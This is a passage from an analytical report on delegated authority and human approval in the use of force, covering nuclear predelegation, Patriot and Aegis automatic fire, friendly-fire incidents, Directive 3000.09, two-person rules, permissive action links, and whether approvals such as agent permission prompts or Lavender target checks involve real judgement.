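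The instructions limited this authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed Strategic Air Command to act only when urgency "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach either of them, and the commander had to ensure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation". *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, summarises a 1957 draft that also restricted the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

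The rules were also stricter where a mistake would do more damage. According to a 1964 White House summary later published by the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president against threats high in the air or at sea, such as an incoming bomber. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach the president first, short of endangering their command. If Soviet forces attacked only American troops abroad, commanders could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike Soviet territory.

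The weak part of this advance authority was the condition that triggered it. In August 1958 James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft that defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat, but gave as an example a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union, China or their allies. In his *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay asked whether such a craft might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

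A version for the Atlantic commander had a more worrying trigger, the loss of communication. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to try every possible means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred. The commander could assume that one had only after establishing that communication was impossible. Much of the text is still secret, and later versions may have replaced it. Silence is poor evidence that the capital has been destroyed, because a technical fault can also cause it. In November 1961 a failure at one relay station in Colorado cut Strategic Air Command's headquarters off from the air defence command and the early-warning radars at the same moment. Bomber crews went on alert before anyone found the cause.

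White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy did not change the instructions, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He still recommended updated instructions the next year, and President Johnson approved them.

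The authority could also spread to people who were never meant to have it. Eisenhower said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", according to the meeting record in Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. He let only a handful of commanders read the instructions. But Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned officers in the field for the government, described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who felt able to order 12 aircraft into action, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. His account appeared in a 1977 newspaper report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. If it is right, the idea of advance authority had spread down the chain of command without its conditions, despite the secrecy.

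Until 1968, one set of standing orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had done nothing. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Johnson recommended changing the orders, and Johnson did. Knight-Boyle writes that later governments ended advance nuclear authority altogether. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution suggests that it lasted at least until the late 1980s, and the rules since then are mostly secret.

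No commander ever used the authority, but this is weak evidence that it was safe. The conditions for using it never arose, and the main danger was that someone would wrongly believe they had.

### Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

Air defence crews work under advance authority every day. The area commander cannot look at each aircraft, so he or she gives a weapons control order that covers all of them:

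| Order | What a crew may fire at | An aircraft nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew holds fire |

A crew can still defend itself under any of the three weapons control statuses. The practical difference between weapons free and weapons tight is that weapons free also lets the crew fire on unidentified aircraft. This makes sense where no friendly or civilian aircraft should be flying. In a crowded sky, it could let the crew shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft because its transponder, the device that answers identification signals, is broken.

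Some weapons can also apply such conditions without a person. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, has settings that range from manual control to automatic firing. Before using the automatic setting, the crew enters criteria such as a target's speed, height and direction. The system then fires a missile at anything that meets them unless someone intervenes. The captain approves the criteria, perhaps hours before any target appears.

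Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes. In an account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s calls it one of the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy".

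### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar. Patriots appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the friendly-fire rate unacceptable and put it at 18% of engagements, which matches two shootdowns of allied aircraft in eleven engagements.

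The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The board added that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the crews of radar planes, who were tracking friendly aircraft and might have told them to hold fire. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a bigger part in choosing targets.

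Iraq never launched the heavy attack for which Patriot's protocol was suited. Its missiles came singly or in small numbers, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That ratio matters a great deal. Let *F* be the number of friendly flights, *f* the chance that the system takes one for a missile, *M* the number of real missiles, and *d* the chance that it detects one. The share of alarms that are false is:

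*fF* ÷ (*fF* + *dM*)

Suppose the system detects every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it gives about four false alarms and nine true ones, so about 31% of its alarms are false. With 900 missiles and the same error rate, fewer than 0.5% are false. The error rate is invented, and many of the real flights never came near a Patriot. Still, a rule of automatic fire that made sense for the war planners expected could be reckless in the war that took place, even with the same system.

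The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their self-defence rules when they fired. A person therefore approved the shot, relying on Patriot's classification. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

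In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army recommended operating Patriot manually and making "every effort" to avoid autonomous fire units, which in Army usage are batteries cut off from higher headquarters. The Army also admitted that too low a percentage of aircraft had been identified in past exercises in the region. The Defense Science Board called the deficiency "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. The people who relied on the automatic protocol therefore had reason to know that its trigger was unreliable.

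### Iran Air 655

Having a person in charge of firing did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killing all 290 people on board. The ship, which carried the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later.

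The captain, Will Rogers, had authority to defend the ship against hostile intent. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be hit before firing. Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and speeding up. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

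Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the incident. The crew had received an early report that the aircraft was an F-14, and they seem to have interpreted later readings to fit it. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, which made this mistake easier to make. The captain of USS Sides, another American warship nearby, had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

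Fogarty thought Rogers's decision was reasonable given the information from his crew, and recommended no punishment. An automatic system with well-chosen criteria might have spared the airliner, since a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code does not closely resemble an attacking fighter. But Patriot's record is a reason not to conclude that machines should decide. The two cases suggest that having an independent check on the result matters more than whether a person or a machine applies the conditions.

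### Gettysburg and the Iran war

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and missiles at the carrier's group, and the cruiser mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first missile struck a jet after its crew had ejected. The second burned out and passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

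A datalink that shares the positions of friendly aircraft and an electronic system that identifies them should have prevented this, but both had been failing for weeks. The datalink had dropped out for about three hours that evening, and the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was not working. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so someone had tagged the two jets "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators, who described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that the systems worked.

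The investigators blamed the captain, Justin Hodges, above all. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available. The investigators also criticised people throughout the chain of command for failing to raise doubts and relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) stresses the shortage of joint training. The cruiser had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

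The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but the officer responsible for the group's battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, although someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even an order at the end of the first minute might have been too late for the second jet, whose crew survived because the missile ran out of fuel.

The Navy relieved Hodges of command and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects. Officials said the fault affecting the identification system existed across the fleet, so other captains had held the same authority with the same unreliable information.

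At least two more friendly-fire incidents have happened in the 2026 Iran war. On 1 March, American time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during Iranian air attacks, and all six crew members survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Preliminary accounts in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* suggest that one Kuwaiti fighter shot them down with three missiles. If so, a pilot, not an automatic battery, made the same mistake three times.

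On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the crash resulted from "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A Pentagon spokesman said the department will use that phrase from now on instead of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Investigators have not said which weapons control orders applied.

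### Cyber operations

The US government has moved cyber operations from case-by-case approval towards advance authority. In October 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, PPD-20, which Edward Snowden leaked the next year. It required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or serious harm to foreign relations. Several departments reviewed proposals first. As an exception, the defense secretary could take emergency action against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack.

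Military officials found the process too slow. An intrusion into an enemy network can take months to prepare and become useless overnight if the owner repairs the flaw. In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with a directive called NSPM-13, which lets the president give authority over a defined set of operations to the defense secretary, who can pass it to Cyber Command. That month Congress also passed a law allowing the national leadership to authorise Cyber Command to take proportionate action abroad if it found that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran was conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks. The action had to be aimed at disrupting that campaign.

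The Washington Post reported that, in an early use of the new authority, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online, around the November 2018 elections. The operation's narrow target and short duration made it a good candidate for permission in advance. Press reports in 2022 described a revision of the directive under President Biden that kept most of the delegation. The directive is classified, so outsiders do not know exactly which conditions commanders now work under.

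Public evidence is also insufficient to judge whether the change has caused harm. Cyber operations used to go to higher officials for approval because nobody could forecast well how far the effects would spread. Officials who defended the 2018 change talked mainly about speed, but a faster process does not improve the forecasts.

### What Directive 3000.09 approves

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may meet this requirement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, though it is often mistaken for a rule that a person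 must approve every shot.

Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. They check whether the design will keep engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intends. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. Development approval also requires a legal review and a testing plan. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the group checks that the weapon has performed under realistic conditions and that operators have the training and controls they need.

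These officials approve a system without seeing the targets it will later engage, and they may have left office by the time it fires. Their approval is therefore advance authority on a very large scale, and its quality depends on whether the tests resembled the places where the weapon is used. Patriot, for example, would have looked good in a test against many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

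The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Much of what Patriot and Aegis do fits that description. The exemption is understandable because these weapons save lives, but they are also the type with the best-documented record of shooting down the wrong aircraft. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

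Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need an update because no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The disagreement matters because a weapon outside the definition avoids the review. Related areas also face pressure for speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A quick approval is riskier for a weapon with an automatic mode than for a rifle, because the former may fire without anyone checking again.

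### Conditions that make advance authority safer

A narrow scope limits the harm a mistake can do. The 1964 nuclear instructions gave commanders the most freedom over the upper air and the open sea, where a wrong decision would kill fewer civilians. In the Cuban crisis, though, even a decision that killed few people at first could have led to a general war. Patriot's automatic fire might have been limited to ballistic missiles, which fly unlike any aircraft. That limit would not have protected the F/A-18 in 2003, because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile.

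So the trigger must also be something that the holder can recognise and that harmless events rarely produce. Neither loss of contact with Washington nor a missing transponder reply meets this standard. Requiring a second, independent sign helps, such as another radar's track or a report from a different headquarters, as long as the two signs don't depend on the same faulty link. Drafters should look for harmless events that would also meet the trigger while they are writing the rule. Lay found several in a few pages by asking what else might fit the words.

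When authority expires, somebody has to ask whether the original reasons for it still hold. The full-response order against China lasted for years after advisers had begun to worry about decisions made in advance. Authority can also end with an event instead of a date, as the authority Eisenhower granted did once the president could be reached. On the Gettysburg, permission to fire on unknown contacts could have tightened automatically when the identification system failed, if the ship had been able to detect the failure. But an enemy might then jam the system to make the ship hold fire, so a captain would need a way to restore the permission.

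The last safeguard is to hold fire by default when the conditions are in doubt. The United States could accept this more easily for nuclear retaliation once it had submarines that could survive a first strike, because a reply that came hours later would still deter. A warship with a missile thirty seconds away doesn't have that time, and holding fire on every unknown contact could lead to hundreds of deaths. Its crew has to rely mostly on a tighter scope, better identification, and a cease-fire order that takes effect in seconds.

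## Two-person consent and technical locks on nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must always work when the person with release authority orders its use and never work otherwise, a requirement specialists call the always/never problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) says American command systems have to operate at all times, even during and after an attack on the country. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, judged that the armed forces handled these demands in the Cold War less well than people knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

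Safeguards against wrongful launch tend to make it harder to carry out a valid launch order, and measures that protect the ability to launch tend to increase the risk of a wrongful one. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew that can't receive the code because its radio is dead. The United States keeps aircraft that can launch land-based missiles if an attack destroys the underground control centres, and each aircraft is one more place from which someone might launch wrongly. Taking the missiles off alert would give a president more time to think. But Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the guidance system often fails to restart after maintenance, so nobody knows how many missiles would return to service.

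### From the president to the launch keys

A two-person rule requires two authorised people each to consent before an act is possible. In the American launch process it applies near the end. Knight-Boyle describes the sequence:

1. Satellites detect a missile launch, or the president contacts a command centre unprompted. Officers set up a conference with the president and senior advisers.
2. The president picks a prepared strike plan, asks for a new one, or waits.
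3. The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". It proves the president's identity but doesn't unlock any weapon.
4. The Pentagon's command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.
5. Launch crews take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message.
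6. If the codes match, the crews unlock the missiles and launch them. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after that.

On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part in a launch, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Land-based missiles can launch in as little as two minutes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse.

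This voting system is a compromise between "always" and "never". Suppose that each crew has a 10% chance of failing to carry out a genuine order, perhaps because an attack has killed its officers, and a 0.1% chance of voting without an order. Suppose also that the crews act independently and need no unlock codes. With these invented figures, the number of votes required has a large effect:

| Votes required from five crews | Genuine order fails | Launch without an order |
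|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Two | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Five | 41% | Practically zero |

Requiring two votes keeps both risks low, but the calculation assumes that the crews act independently. A false order that reached all five crews with valid codes would defeat the two-vote requirement.

### Where one person is enough

The US president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness". Missiles could arrive from Russia in about 30 minutes, or from a submarine near the coast in about 15, so a president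 might have less than ten minutes to decide.

Officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without an obvious crisis, officers would ask why. They would probably have time to ask. But a launch crew underground would not know the reason for an order and could only check that it was authentic. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training for this job, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

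Two officials have tried to informally add a second person's consent to nuclear orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Milley asked officers to call him if such an order came in the last days of President Trump's first term. Officers had no legal duty to wait for either man's agreement.

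Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reforms guarded against unauthorised launches, whereas current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. One bill introduced in 2025 would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. Another would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal.

Knight-Boyle argues against requiring a second official's consent in general. That person might be dead or unreachable, or might disagree while enemy missiles were on their way. A defense secretary also owes the job to the president, and giving an unelected official a veto raises constitutional problems. These objections are strong for retaliation but weaker for a first strike, where waiting usually does less harm and a deadlock means no missiles are launched.

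Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, proposed requiring the defense secretary and the attorney general, or their designees, to certify a launch order, except "under conditions of enemy attack". The exception would be the difficulty, because someone would have to decide whether an attack was under way, and that person might be the president who wanted to launch. The strike cell in Syria had the same freedom to decide whether an exception applied when it declared its own strikes to be self-defence.

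### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Designers bury the lock so deep that bypassing it would require taking the weapon apart, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The lock stops even people who would disobey a written two-person rule. Splitting the code between two people can make their joint consent a physical requirement.

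The United States developed these locks partly because of its weapons in Europe. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a single American sentry as the main barrier to their use. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

Missile submarines went without equivalent locks for much longer. Knight-Boyle reports that until 1997 some crews were still technically able to launch without a code from outside. A submarine may lose contact with its government just when a war begins, so a lock that depends on a message could prevent it from retaliating, which is its main purpose. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force denies that crews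 ever used such a code. If Blair was right, the command responsible for ensuring that the missiles could always be launched when ordered had quietly disabled a safeguard against unauthorized launch.

Even a perfect lock checks only whether someone has the code, so it will open for a president who has misread a warning.

### B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface in the Atlantic. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare it for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped stop him.

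It is unclear who held release authority over the torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), captains had oral instructions to use these weapons if an American attack holed the hull. In the usual account, a captain needed the consent of all three senior officers aboard. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) repeats this account but warns that details are controversial. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describe a different rule on B-130, a submarine on the same mission, where the officer guarding the torpedo told the captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters.

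The best-known account of what happened on B-59 comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C, officers fainting from bad air, and hours of explosions against the hull. The Americans were dropping practice charges to signal the submarine to surface. They had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the Soviet captains later said it never reached them. Savitsky could not contact Moscow and shouted that the war might already have started. He ordered the torpedo made ready, then decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, though Orlov does not mention a vote or veto.

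Other crew members say the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced. An American aircraft flew over, firing past the submarine and dropping bright flares to take photographs. Savitsky thought he was under attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. The historian Plokhy recounts in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war* how a signals officer's searchlight then jammed in the hatch. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw an American ship signalling an apology and called off the order.

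Both accounts may be right. Peace News, drawing on Plokhy's book, points out that Orlov and two crewmates all remember Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still underwater, so he may have given the order twice. The evidence is thin. In 2002 Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Orlov. But according to the National Security Archive (2022), one of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, said in 2012 that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. Ketov was on a different submarine, and the others who described the exchange on the bridge had not witnessed it. Arkhipov was there, but in his only known public talk on the subject he said only that a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons, and did not mention his own part.

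B-59 is therefore weak evidence for a formal consent rule, but better evidence for having a second person who can see something the first cannot. If Arkhipov had followed Savitsky below, he would have had only the captain's word that the Americans were attacking. He also had the standing to call the captain back, which a junior officer might not have had.

### Petrov, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. His job was to assess the warning and report it up the chain of command, and he reported it as a false alarm. He had no authority to launch nuclear weapons or to forbid a launch.

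Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Although he was not certain, he was right that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as heat from missile engines.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. A launch would have required senior officers to believe him and the Soviet leadership to give the order, and radars might have contradicted the satellites first. But if the leadership had given the order, a two-person rule at the launch keys would not have helped, because both officers would have had a genuine order and no reason to doubt it.

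American warning crews try to avoid this error by comparing data from satellites, which detect heat, with data from radars, which detect the missiles themselves. This is a good check because the same cloud is unlikely to trigger a false alarm in both. However, Knight-Boyle writes that the radars may need about ten minutes after a launch to detect the missiles, and a president could decide to launch before then.

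### Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota went to a bunker to collect 12 unarmed cruise missiles bound for disposal. Six of the missiles they took had nuclear warheads. An officer looked at the missiles under the bomber's right wing and signed for 12 unarmed ones, the Sun Journal reported, but the nuclear missiles were under the left wing. The bomber flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day.

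Airmen had several chances to notice the mistake. Each missile had a small window that showed what kind of warhead it carried, and two-person teams were supposed to compare paperwork, bar codes and serial numbers before moving it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong At Minot* (2007). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that four separate groups should have checked the payload before take-off. Staff had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of paper.

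An airman at Barksdale who had come to collect the missiles noticed something odd. A supervisor secured them more than 36 hours after they had left the bunker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*. Nobody had tried to use a weapon, so the incident provides little evidence about locks. It was a failure of custody in which people worked in teams throughout but skipped the checks.

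The faults behind the Minot incident were less of a coincidence than a former White House official suggested in The American Prospect's *The Minot Incident* by blaming faults "that never were to line up on a single day". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led a Pentagon-commissioned review, told senators that nuclear inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness. The Air Force also stored nuclear and conventional weapons in the same bunker, though Kristensen's *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* reports that it has since stopped. Separate storage is probably more effective than requiring another signature, because a tired crew cannot pick up the wrong kind of missile if the bunker holds only one kind.

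### When another guard makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding guards could reduce security in three ways.

- **Shared causes.** Backups help only if they don't fail together. An extra guard could also be the insider who helps thieves, and one traitor may be able to disable the others.
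- **Shirking.** People work less carefully when they think someone else will catch a mistake.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels safer may take more risks. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan raised a similar worry about helping new nuclear states to make their weapons safer, which could backfire if it made them overconfident.

Shared causes matter most at Minot. If each of the four groups had missed a nuclear missile once in 100 times, for unrelated reasons, all four would have missed it once in 100 million. But if slack standards at the base led each group to skip its check half the time, all four would skip it once in 16. These rates are invented, but they show how counting checks can greatly overstate safety. Shirking may also have played a part, since the officer who looked under only one wing may have trusted the people who loaded the other.

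In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that extra guards can cause trouble and suggested further ways this could happen, such as weakening guards' sense that they are valued members of a team. But he replied that such arguments show only that planners must think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan acknowledged this limit. A computer model in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared causes. A model can show that these effects are possible, but not how large they are at a real base.

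In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman endorsed Sagan's reasons and added another, that conscientious people find ways around security when it gets in the way of their work.

Sagan's point about insiders applies less to a two-person rule than to guards, because each new guard is another person with access to the weapons, while requiring a second person's consent prevents anyone from acting alone. In both cases, people can still shirk by leaving the checking to each other, and a single cause can make them all fail. For example, two officers can trust the same false label, as the approvers at Minab apparently did.

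### Promises to keep humans in control

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification.

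In 2023, members of Congress proposed a ban on spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill stalled, and the annual defence law passed in December 2024 instead included a statement of policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. The 2025 bills on first strikes deal with which people must agree to a launch. They would not settle how much of the work leading up to that decision a machine may do. This question is becoming more practical because the Pentagon is replacing many parts of a command network that some estimate has 250 separate systems, according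 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

None of these commitments defines "human control". A president with eight minutes to decide and a machine's summary of the evidence might count as in control, even without time to question the summary. The commitments also don't specify how many people must be involved, or whether those people need information from outside the system advising them.

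The 2022 American promise is broader than the Lima statement because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as the decision itself. On a plausible reading, it would prevent the United States from replacing an officer in Petrov's position with software. Under the Lima wording, a government could do that and still claim that a human decides.

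## When a human approval is a real judgement

A person can hold release authority, sign every request and still decide nothing. The signature establishes who must answer for the action, which helps investigators afterwards, but it prevents harm only if the approver would have turned down a bad request. An approval is a real judgement when four conditions hold:

1. The approver has the facts that separate a good request from a bad one.
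2. The approver has enough time to weigh them.
3. The approver is competent to judge what they mean.
4. The approver can refuse at a bearable cost, and the refusal takes effect.

Having plenty of one condition does not make up for lacking another. The officer in Erbil had the training and the power to refuse, but did not know about the families in the house. Underground launch crews can confirm that a nuclear order is authentic but not why the president gave it, and Harold Hering's discharge showed that an officer could be discharged for asking. More time would not have helped a lawyer whose file listed the Minab school as a naval building.

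An approver who meets all four conditions can still be wrong. We can test whether a reviewer is judging at all by comparing how often they refuse bad requests with how often they refuse good ones. If the two rates are the same, the approvals involve no real judgement. The overall approval rate is not enough to show this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That rate would be about right if 7% of the requests were harmful, but much too high if a third were.

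### Lavender

The best-known allegation of token approval concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination. Fortune (2024) reported that the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described the system in April 2024 and shared their accounts with the Guardian. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects, and early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One source spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, and checked only that the person was male.

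+972 also reported that Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples, a person with the same name as a Hamas member and a person who had inherited someone's phone number. What the officer checked matters more than the 20 seconds it took, because a man who shares a fighter's name will pass a check of whether he is male, however long the check takes. If the source's account is right, the officer lacked information as well as time.

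The army says that the system's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they conclude that officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

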